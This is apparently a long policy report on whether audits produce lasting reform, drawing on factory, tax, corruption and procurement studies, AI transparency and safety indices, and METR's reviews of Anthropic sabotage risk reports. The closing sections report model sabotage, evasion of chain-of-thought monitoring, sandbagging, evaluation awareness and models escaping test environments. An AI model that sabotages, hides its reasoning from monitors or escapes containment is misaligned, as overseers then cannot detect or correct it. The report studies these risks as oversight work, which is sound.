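Keeping the criteria secret is different from keeping a sample secret. A developer can't meet a standard it has never seen, and can't easily dispute a finding that it fell short. Customers and insurers would also have trouble knowing what a pass meant. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, but they also want procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, and companies to have a fair chance to correct mistakes. An auditor with secret criteria would find it hard to meet all of these demands.

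A developer also learns nothing from secret criteria until the audit is over. If reviewers don't know that they should have a week with the test results, some will make do with an hour. Kosola and colleagues cite earlier research on restaurants, which found that announced inspections encourage managers to take charge of food safety themselves, which can lead to better grades in later inspections. European law nevertheless requires food inspections to be unannounced unless the inspector has to give notice to do the job.

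The criteria wouldn't stay secret for long either. After one audit a developer knows what the auditor asked for, and after three it can probably predict the fourth. A large company can also hire a former auditor, which a small one may not be able to afford, so secrecy could favour the companies with the most money to spend on preparation.

Schools publish the syllabus and keep the exam questions secret. An auditor could likewise publish the rule that reviewers must have a week with the test results and the power to stop a release, and say that records made at the time will count for more than forms. The developer wouldn't know in advance which releases, interviewees or logs the auditor would choose. The auditor could publish those choices afterwards, as long as it drew a new sample for the next audit.

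The six companies that signed the September accord will know which topics their audits will cover, because they are writing the list. Their auditors can still decide which releases and logs to check, and whom to interview, without telling the companies in advance.

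## When do audits lead to lasting reform?

An auditor who picks releases at random gives a developer good reason to review all of them this year. Finding out whether the reviews stay better requires comparing audited organisations with similar unaudited ones, preferably for years. Economists have done this for factories, local governments and taxpayers, and in the best of their studies, audits were assigned at random.

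Auditors usually go where something has already gone wrong. Injuries at a factory tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector visits, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the inspector's effect by including improvement due to chance.

### Fewer injuries for five years

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012) describes how Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected firms with 409 that had been eligible but not chosen, matching them by industry, region and number of employees. The firms had 34 employees on average, and each had a single site.

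Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than uninspected firms. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest the researchers followed any firm. They found no sign that inspections put firms out of business or reduced employment, but their sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out an 8% fall.

Levine and his colleagues used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that firms have to keep, because an inspection doesn't change anyone's reasons for recording claims. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, so a safer factory can appear more dangerous after an inspection. When the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large plants reported more than doubled.

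It is less clear why the improvement lasted. Levine suggests that firms may have fixed the faults inspectors cited, learned from them, or paid more attention to safety afterwards. The first explanation most easily accounts for an improvement lasting five years, since a guard bolted onto a saw stays there even if the firm stops thinking about safety.

### Roads built under threat of an audit

An audit can also have an effect before it happens. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. Normally a village had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 of the villages, chosen at random by district, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

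Olken then measured how much money went missing. Engineers dug samples out of each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. The team also built four short test roads to see how much material disappears when nobody steals any. On average, 27.7% of reported spending was missing in villages without the audit threat, and 19.2% in villages with it. The estimated reduction ranges from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical adjustments used.

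The engineers took their measurements before the final audits. Some villages had already had an audit during construction, but they did no better than villages still waiting for their first. So the threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement, rather than anything the auditors told people to fix.

Olken did not follow the villages to their next project, so the experiment can't show whether officials stayed more honest. But the extra gravel stayed in the road. A temporary change in behaviour can have a lasting result if people make something durable while they expect an audit, and a carefully reviewed AI model might be another example of something durable.

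Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as badly kept ledgers, and seldom proved theft. Prosecutions were rare, and officials had more to fear from the public meeting where auditors read out their findings. The threat worked best on village heads who faced an election within two years.

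Some officials may have found another way to benefit. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. On average, 30% of all households got such work. The auditors didn't check who got the jobs. Olken thinks the hiring was probably a substitute for stealing, though officials may also have wanted workers they could trust.

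The audits may have displaced other checks too. Olken had also tried to involve villagers in monitoring by sending hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. Another paper titled *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) found that these efforts substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. People may leave the checking to the professionals. A developer's own staff might do the same once an outside auditor arrives, even though they usually know more than the auditor does.

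### Mayors who had been audited before

Brazil's municipal audits make it possible to look for effects years later. From 2003 the federal comptroller's office chose municipalities by public lottery and sent each one a team of 10 to 15 auditors, who spent a week or two checking how it had used federal money. Some municipalities were drawn more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) uses lotteries held between 2006 and 2013 to compare municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Only chance in the earlier lotteries determined which group a municipality was in.

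Auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those that hadn't. They found about as much mismanagement, such as badly completed documents, in both groups. The effect on corruption didn't seem to weaken as years passed since the last audit, although the estimates are imprecise.

Avis and colleagues think that past audits mattered because mayors who had been through one, or heard about one nearby, came to expect more audits. Every municipality in a state had much the same chance of a future audit, but mayors didn't know how large that chance was. The comptroller held as many as seven lotteries in some years and one in others. Each additional audited neighbour cut corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station, but had no detectable effect in those without local media.

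The comptroller also published its audit reports online and sent them to prosecutors and the police. Municipalities that had been audited before were about 20% more likely to face a police crackdown or have a mayor convicted. In Avis and colleagues' statistical model, fear of legal consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption, and elections account for much less.

The weakness of this study is that the same agency carried out the first audit and measured the result, so mayors may have learned to hide corruption from its auditors rather than give it up. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. The mix of offences stayed the same, and auditors didn't find less when they returned to the same areas of spending. That makes hiding less likely, but an independent measure like Olken's would be more convincing.

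Similar audits had a shorter-lived effect in Puerto Rico. According to a study that Avis and colleagues summarise, reports released just before an election reduced corruption, but the improvement had disappeared by later rounds of audits. Unlike Brazilian mayors, politicians there could anticipate the audits.

### What taxpayers do afterwards

Tax authorities have the longest records of what people do after an audit, because taxpayers file a return every year. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) uses data from a British programme of random audits covering more than 53,000 returns. Audited people reported owing more tax for five years after the audit. These later changes in reporting brought in 60–65% of the revenue from the audits, so counting only the money recovered directly would miss most of the benefit.

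Only people whose tax returns contained errors changed their behaviour. The effect lasted longer for stable income than for income that varies from year to year. Someone who has learned how to declare the rent from a flat can do the same next year, but the lesson is less useful if the income keeps changing.

Audits also change people's reporting more when they have more room to misreport. *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* cites American research in which audits raised reported wages by 0.4% over three years and reported self-employment income by 7.5%. Employers report wages to the tax authority, so wage earners have little to correct after an audit.

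An audit can also make people less honest. In laboratory games about tax, players often declare less income straight after an audit because they think another is unlikely to follow soon. Researchers call this the "bomb crater effect", after soldiers who supposedly sheltered in fresh craters because they thought no shell would land in the same place twice. Something similar may happen in large companies. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (Jason DeBacker and colleagues, 2015) found that American corporations avoided tax more aggressively for a few years after an audit and then sharply reduced their avoidance, as if they were guessing when the next audit was due. These audits were not random, so the evidence is weaker than the British evidence, but AI developers are more like these corporations than like self-employed people.

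### Why Chilean buyers gave up auctions

In Chile, audits of public purchasing pushed organisations towards worse practice, although the auditors were competent and the rules sensible. Chilean public bodies can buy by auction, where any qualified firm may bid, or by direct contract with a supplier they choose. The government wanted more auctions because they are more open and competitive, but *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) found that the audits led public bodies to hold fewer auctions.

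In 2011 and 2012 the national comptroller gave each public body a secret score for its importance. Bodies just above certain cutoffs were 16–19 percentage points more likely to be audited than those just below, but the two groups were otherwise similar. The share of spending that went through auctions was 7–9 points lower in bodies just above the cutoffs, and the share that went through direct contracts was 6–8 points higher. The effect of an audit itself must be larger, since many bodies would have been treated the same on either side of a cutoff. The data are too limited to estimate how much larger.

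More than half of the shift consisted of contracts that buyers justified as emergencies, the excuse that is hardest to check. The shift was mostly away from auctions with more than three bidders. More of the business went to firms that had sold to the same body before, and prices rose for the goods the researchers could compare.

The explanation lies in the auditors' checklist. It had 53 possible checks aimed mainly at auctions but only four to seven for direct contracts, because an auction has more steps and more rules. Each check was reasonable by itself. Together they made the better procedure riskier for the person using it:

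expected findings = number of checks × chance that each check turns up a mistake

Suppose a developer's full release review has 20 steps that an auditor can check, while its shortened review for minor updates has four. If staff make a detectable mistake in 5% of steps, the auditor will find an average of one mistake per full review and one per five shortened reviews. A manager who wants a clean audit therefore has a reason to classify more releases as minor updates, even though all the auditor's findings will be correct.

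The comptroller later ran extra audits and recorded every check on 105 contracts. Auctions received more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts and produced twice as many findings. Formal penalties were rare, but buyers had to explain mistakes to their superiors. In a later survey of 213 purchasing officers, 73% thought the overall consequences of a finding were at least as bad as losing 5% of a year's income.

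The shift to direct contracts had halved by the second year. This may be partly because other organisations were catching up, as they were audited themselves or heard from colleagues what auditors looked for. A shrinking gap between audited and unaudited organisations therefore doesn't always mean that the audited ones have returned to their old practices.

Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors could check the same number of steps in each procedure, or scrutinize the reasons people give for using the shorter one. They could also audit heavy users of the shorter procedure more often, and treat small mistakes in the longer one more leniently. Auditors would find fewer mistakes under some of these changes, which may be hard to accept for an agency that measures success by its findings.

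### What the lasting effects had in common

The studies differ in ways that might explain their results:

| Audits | What was at stake | Were findings public? | Could the auditor return? | Source of the outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California workplaces | Penalties and the cost of injuries | Not examined | Yes, but no visit was promised | Workers' compensation claims |
| Indonesian roads | Public shame, elections, rarely prosecution | Read out in the village | Yes, some villages had two audits | Independent engineers |
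| Brazilian municipalities | Prosecution and elections | Yes, on the internet | Yes, by lottery | The same audit agency |
| British taxpayers | Unpaid tax and penalties | No | Yes, but no audit was promised | Taxpayers' later returns |
| Chilean purchasing | Careers and reputation | Yes, on the internet | Yes | Records of all purchases |

Publication can't be essential, because British taxpayers changed their behaviour for five years after private audits. It isn't enough either. Chile published its reports and had nearly every other condition one might want: officials who cared about the result, auditors who could come back, and good independent data. These conditions seem to make people respond more strongly to whatever the auditor checks, and in Chile officials responded by avoiding auctions.

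The contrasts within each study are better evidence than these comparisons between countries, which differ in much more than their audits. Audits had more effect on Indonesian village heads who were about to face voters, on taxpayers who had made errors, and on Brazilian municipalities with a radio station that could spread news about their neighbours. None of the researchers randomly varied whether the auditor promised to return, so the evidence for repeat visits comes mainly from Brazilian mayors' expectations and from the corporations that seemed to relax between audits.

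Reform seems most likely to last when the auditor finds a real fault, someone stands to lose if it isn't fixed, and the fix doesn't depend on people staying alert. The audit criteria must also not make the safer procedure riskier for the people who use it than the less safe one. This judgement is based on a handful of studies, and no experiment has tested these conditions together.

### How AI developers compare

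AI developers in December 2026 meet some of these conditions. Under Illinois law, an auditor will return every year, and there are rules on publishing the results. Most of the organisations in these studies had less assurance of repeat audits. The September accord is weaker because it is voluntary. The companies also choose and hire their own auditors, whereas governments carried out the audits in all five studies. An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat suggests that this difference matters a good deal.

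The largest gap is in outcome data, because AI safety has no equivalent of workers' compensation claims. The public learned that models had escaped test environments from the companies' own disclosures, and a good audit might well improve the monitoring that detects such escapes. The number of recorded escapes would then rise as the company became safer, just as the number of logged injuries rose after inspections.

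There are also too few developers for a study like the Californian one. Suppose the six companies in the accord each had ten recorded incidents per year, or 60 in all. A 9.4% reduction would mean about six fewer incidents, but chance alone could easily move the total by seven or eight. The most serious accidents would be much rarer, and may never have happened.

The 9% improvement in safety at Californian factories is therefore not a reliable estimate of what audits would achieve at AI developers. Reforms may also last for a different length of time, because factories keep the same machines for years while AI developers replace their models every few months. If the British tax results are a guide, an improvement to how a company controls access to its models should outlast a fix to the tests for one model.

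The Chilean result may apply to AI audits better than the others, because it depends on a simple incentive and arose in a well-run system with little corruption. In Illinois, auditors will check developers against frameworks that the developers write themselves. A company that makes many specific promises will probably break a few, so it may get a worse report than a company with a short, vague framework. The auditor can watch for this by comparing each year's framework with the last and asking why any promise was removed.

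## What have public scores and required audits changed at AI companies?

Nobody has randomly assigned audits to AI companies, the way California did with factories. In the closest thing to an experiment, researchers published error rates for some companies' face-analysis software and only later tested other companies' software. Since 2023, outside groups have scored the large AI developers on openness and safety, and New York City has required audits of hiring software.

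### Three companies named, two not

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) could tell from a photograph whether someone was male or female. The photographs showed members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. All three products made very few mistakes on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women.

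Buolamwini and Gebru ran these tests in May 2017. They sent the companies an anonymised version of the paper that December and named the companies publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests on the same photographs in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is a product's highest error rate for any group minus its lowest.

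| Company | Named in 2018? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

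All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates similar to those of the named companies 15 months earlier.

The audit very probably caused much of this improvement. IBM and Microsoft both cited *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, and no law required them to change anything. Competition may have helped. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several rivals at once put more pressure on each, because none wanted to be the one that hadn't fixed the problem. Microsoft and Megvii released their updates a day apart, though that could be a coincidence.

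The size of the effect is much less certain, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017. If their products had also been improving, some of the named companies' progress would have happened without the audit. Raji and Buolamwini also didn't choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon after learning that it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, which makes Kairos a poor stand-in for a company unaffected by the audit.

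### How far the improvement reached

A company could have earned a better score by fitting its software to this one set of faces. The researchers hadn't shared the photographs with the companies, but the published paper contained enough detail for someone to rebuild the set.

A company can also report a lower error rate by choosing which answers to count. IBM ran its own version of the test, counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. Both figures may be correct, but a customer who uses every answer the software gives will get an error rate closer to 16.97%.

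In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tried different faces and tasks. In October 2019 they ran software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. Researchers had already publicly audited Microsoft and Amazon on gender, but not Clarifai.

| Company | Earlier public audit on gender? | Gap in guessing gender | Gap in guessing age |
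|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | No | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Microsoft's improvement on gender carried over to faces outside the original test, so it didn't come only from fitting the software to the parliamentarians in that test. Amazon's gap was also tiny, a little over a year after the test that put it at 31 points. The two test sets aren't directly comparable, and all three companies sold software that recognises celebrities by name, so these faces may not have been entirely new to them. Still, Amazon seems to have responded to being named much as the first three companies did.

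On age, however, both audited companies still had gaps of about 29 points, larger than Clarifai's. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the publicly audited task. The evidence is incomplete because they had no earlier measurements of the age gap, which might once have been worse. But a customer who took the gender scores as a sign that the software now treated everyone equally would have been wrong. *Two-Face* (2021) cites several later audits of commercial face recognition that also found persistent disparities.

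The repairs had drawbacks. To make its training data more diverse, IBM collected photographs from Flickr of people who had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Raji and colleagues also doubt that guessing gender was worth improving, since the task can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the error rates are equal.

In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. These decisions were a larger change than any software update. The companies made them during mass protests over racism in the United States, so the audits were at most part of the reason. Campaigners had been citing *Gender Shades* for two years by then, and it probably strengthened their case.

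### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they tell the public about their foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models that people use to build other products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give a company one point for each of 100 indicators it meets, such as disclosing how much computing power it used or who tested the model before release.

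| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

For the first edition, the researchers searched for information the companies had already published. For the second, they asked the companies to report on every indicator. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those disclosures earned a point, the average score without them would have been about 41, not far above the previous year's 37, and most of the rise came from companies disclosing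 more when the researchers asked.

Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Score gains varied widely, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one.

This index is harder to game than a count of release forms because it measures whether companies publish information. But a company can still publish something useless. Under the original rules, it could earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation". The researchers later tightened that indicator by asking companies to list the abilities they had specifically trained the model to have.

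The average then fell by 17 points in 2025, but much of the drop came from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Nine companies appeared in both editions, and their average fell by only about six points, from 55 to 49. The newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22, while the five that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024.

The six-point fall is hard to interpret, because most of the indicators were new and several were deliberately stricter. The researchers also wrote the reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own the year before. Reports by the researchers scored about half as high as reports by companies, partly because outsiders can't disclose a company's secrets.

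The best evidence that companies really became less open is that some stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider in 2024 but disclosed no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the size of its training data, and Meta, which had published a technical report on Llama 2, didn't publish one for Llama 4. Companies also became less willing to take part, and one said its team was too busy. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers approached sent in a report, compared with 7 of 23 in 2025.

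Not every company kept making these disclosures. Facts published about one model usually stay public, but the company must decide again whether to publish similar facts about its next model.

### Why some companies opened up and others didn't

IBM raised its score from 64 to 95, the highest in the index's history. Almost all of its disclosures followed the format of sample answers that the researchers had supplied for 2025. This looks like the reverse engineering that law schools practised, but the information was real. For example, IBM is the only company that told the public which licensed data it had used.

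IBM also had commercial reasons to be open. It sells mainly to businesses, and it advertises these models as trustworthy. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that sell to both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask what went into the model.

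Other companies disclosed less partly because of competition. Google told the researchers that figures on computing power could help rivals work out its methods, and Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data.

Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, a public score may get a reluctant company to do only slightly better than its worst competitors.

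The law accounts for little of what happened up to 2025. The European Union's code of practice appeared partway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues believe it had no effect on the results. Companies that had signed at least part of the code scored 11 points higher on average, but that may be because more open companies were more willing to sign.

In later editions of the index, it will be harder to tell why scores rise. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the researchers have matched some of their indicators to the official template. If companies comply, their scores on those indicators will rise even if they don't care about the index.

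The index's influence is clearest where a company published something in response to the researchers' questions. For example, Wan and colleagues report that the 2025 edition led some companies to disclose how they protect their model weights from theft. To find its other effects, someone would have to ask the companies. Kogen took this approach in a 2022 study of a different index, which ranks technology companies on privacy and free expression (cited in Bommasani and colleagues). Kogen read that index's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced the companies.

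### Grades for safety

A company can be open about dangerous practices, so a transparency score doesn't measure safety. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practices directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. Seven experts review evidence about each company and grade it in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, and the institute averages their grades.

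Anthropic received the top grade in the first edition, in December 2024, but that was only a C. It has had a C+ in every edition since. The fourth edition, from July 2026, shows these changes:

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
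| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The reviewers choose their own weights, and two of the 37 indicators, covering companies' responses to serious incidents and military use, were new. Both could lower a company's grade even if it had changed nothing since the winter. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and answering it is one of the indicators.

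The reviewers' findings are more informative than the letter grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will manage severe risks. The Future of Life Institute notes that legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union were approaching. The law is therefore the most likely cause, though the index had also been grading these frameworks and may have influenced their content. The reviewers thought the frameworks were weak. Some lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits, or left it unclear who could stop a release.

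However, four of the same companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some made a pause depend on what their competitors did, so competition was the stated reason for at least some of these changes. The prospect of a lower grade didn't prevent them. The reviewers criticised Anthropic, among others, but it kept its C+ and first place.

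No change in the fourth edition is clearly due to the grades. The evidence would be more convincing if a company adopted a recommendation that no law requires and that its rivals haven't adopted. For example, the institute has told Meta to strengthen its whistleblower protections and Google DeepMind to appoint an executive responsible for risk. If either company did so within a year and its staff said the index was the reason, that would be fairly persuasive.

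The reviewers also rely on public documents and on what companies say about themselves. They can tell whether a framework has improved, but seldom whether the company follows it. A company could raise its grade by decoupling, that is, by improving the document without changing how it reviews releases.

### Hiring software in New York

An audit required by law should be harder for a company to ignore than a bad public score. New York City's Local Law 144 is an early test of this for AI. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote have needed a yearly independent audit of each tool for race and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

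Very few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The other 373 may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts no audit is breaking the law, has concluded that its tool falls outside it, or doesn't use such a tool. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) cite employers' discretion as an example of how loose wording undermines an audit requirement.

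The same discretion makes the results in published audits look better than those of the typical tool. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Almost all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them.

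Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. They also made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and three-quarters never reached the right department.

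In the deterrence model's terms, p was close to zero, so an employer that was unsure whether the law applied risked little by staying silent. This is less of a problem for the Illinois law on frontier developers, because it covers a few well-known companies and people would notice a missing report. But even an audit commissioned on time can miss what it was supposed to check.

### An audit that passes and misses the point

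Jin and colleagues studied this problem in software that American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. When a crime scene sample contains DNA from several people, the software estimates how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a suspect was one of them. More than 90 American laboratories use the leading product, STRmix. Before a laboratory uses such software on real cases, it has to test how well the software works in that laboratory. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits, although the laboratory usually runs them itself.

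The software becomes less reliable when, for example, more people have contributed to a sample or the sample contains very little DNA. A laboratory should test the software to find out where the results start to go wrong, and not use it beyond that point. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

A standard from 2020, called ASB 018, sets out what the tests should include. Jin and colleagues compared five published reports with the standard's formal requirements and then with its aims. All five could be read as meeting the requirements, yet they fell short of the aims at every stage of the audit, from its scope to the final report:

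- The standard aims for tests of the whole process, including the analyst who estimates how many people contributed to a sample. The laboratories mainly tested the software.
- It aims for limits on use based on the failures that testing reveals. The reports avoided calling errors failures and set no such limits.
- It aims for enough documentation to let outsiders check the work. The reports left out details they would need.

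All of this could happen without a laboratory cheating, because the standard leaves important terms undefined and requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" various matters, which they can do with little or no testing. It also treats the parts of the audit as separate items, so a laboratory can complete each one without using what it learned from the one before.

Five reports are too few to show how common the problem is. Jin and colleagues also relied on what the laboratories wrote down, and some laboratories may have done more than they reported. The study did not compare practice before and after ASB 018, so it can't show whether the standard improved anything. It does show that a laboratory can truthfully claim to have met the standard without finding out where its software fails.

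Such a claim can do harm because people rely on it. In one federal case, the court counted compliance with the relevant standards in favour of admitting the software's results. Researchers call it audit washing when an audit gives false assurance by lending credibility to an inadequate system. This can happen even when everyone has followed the rules honestly, if the rules require too little and readers assume they require more.

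The same could easily happen with release reviews. Suppose a standard says that a developer "shall consider" the results of dangerous-capability tests before it releases a model. The developer would pass if the auditor found a record of a meeting where the results were on the agenda for five minutes. If the standard instead required reviewers to have the results for a week, and the developer to state beforehand which results would stop the release, that record would not be enough to pass.

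The wording matters even more when the companies write it. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that standards set by the audited organisations can fail to ensure an adequate audit. The six companies in the September accord are setting their own minimum standards, and their lawyers will probably prefer standards that say "consider" to ones that say "stop".

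## What changed when AI developers let auditors in?

METR has had better access to AI developers than the experts who grade them from public documents. Since 2025 it has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, using confidential material as well as the published text. These reviews are narrower than a full audit, because METR criticises Anthropic's argument rather than making its own. But METR has published enough about the drafts to show what Anthropic changed.

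### A checklist and a correction

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that the risk of "sabotage" by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here meant harmful actions a model might take on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning its successors' training data. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft, including the passages it planned to cut before publication. The two organisations exchanged drafts and questions for two months before METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

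Early on, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions the review would depend on. For each, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently weaken the abilities METR was worried about. Another was that METR could see the model's full written reasoning, not just a summary.

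Outsiders can hardly establish such things by testing the model, so METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, and to let METR interview employees who hadn't read them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR approach other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. This was limited verification for a long list of answers, and METR couldn't publish them for others to examine.

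The checklist did produce one important correction. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises incriminating thoughts, a model may learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

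Anthropic apparently misunderstood how it had trained its own model until someone outside the company asked about it twice. The correction wasn't gaming, since it weakened Anthropic's own case. The training was already over, which also rules out an observation effect.

### Fewer objections

METR grades its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue casts real doubt on one of the claims without overturning the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn it. An earlier version of the 2025 review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version contained 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

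The number of objections fell from 23 to 12, but Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original ones, because some of the final 12 were new. If four were new, Anthropic had dealt with 15 of the original 23. METR published only the final version, so readers can't tell which 15 these were, or whether Anthropic supplied better evidence, softened a claim or explained something in a call.

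The next review was more open. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a similar report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February 2026 and received a revised report on 3 March. It then published a review of each version and listed the two significant and six minor objections it had dropped.

All eight were about the report's reasoning or wording. For example, METR had objected that the report considered mainly reinforcement learning as a source of dangerous goals, when other stages of training might produce them too. A company can address an objection like that by rewriting a few paragraphs, and six days would have been too short to retrain a model.

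A better-argued report is useful, but a drop in objections measures the quality of the report, not the safety of the company. Anthropic was somewhat like a developer that honestly writes up release reviews it has already held, which improves its records without changing its practices.

METR repeated one of its main objections in a later review. In October 2025 it thought Anthropic had underestimated how far evaluation awareness might distort its tests of the model's behaviour. In March 2026 this was again central to their disagreement, and METR again recommended investigating it. Anthropic may have worked on the problem between the reviews, and newer models may have made it harder, but the first review clearly hadn't led to a solution that satisfied METR.

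### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

In May 2026 METR published a review of the section on automated research in another Anthropic report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its main premise was that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The model scored too high on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for the tests to reveal its limits, so Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 employees.

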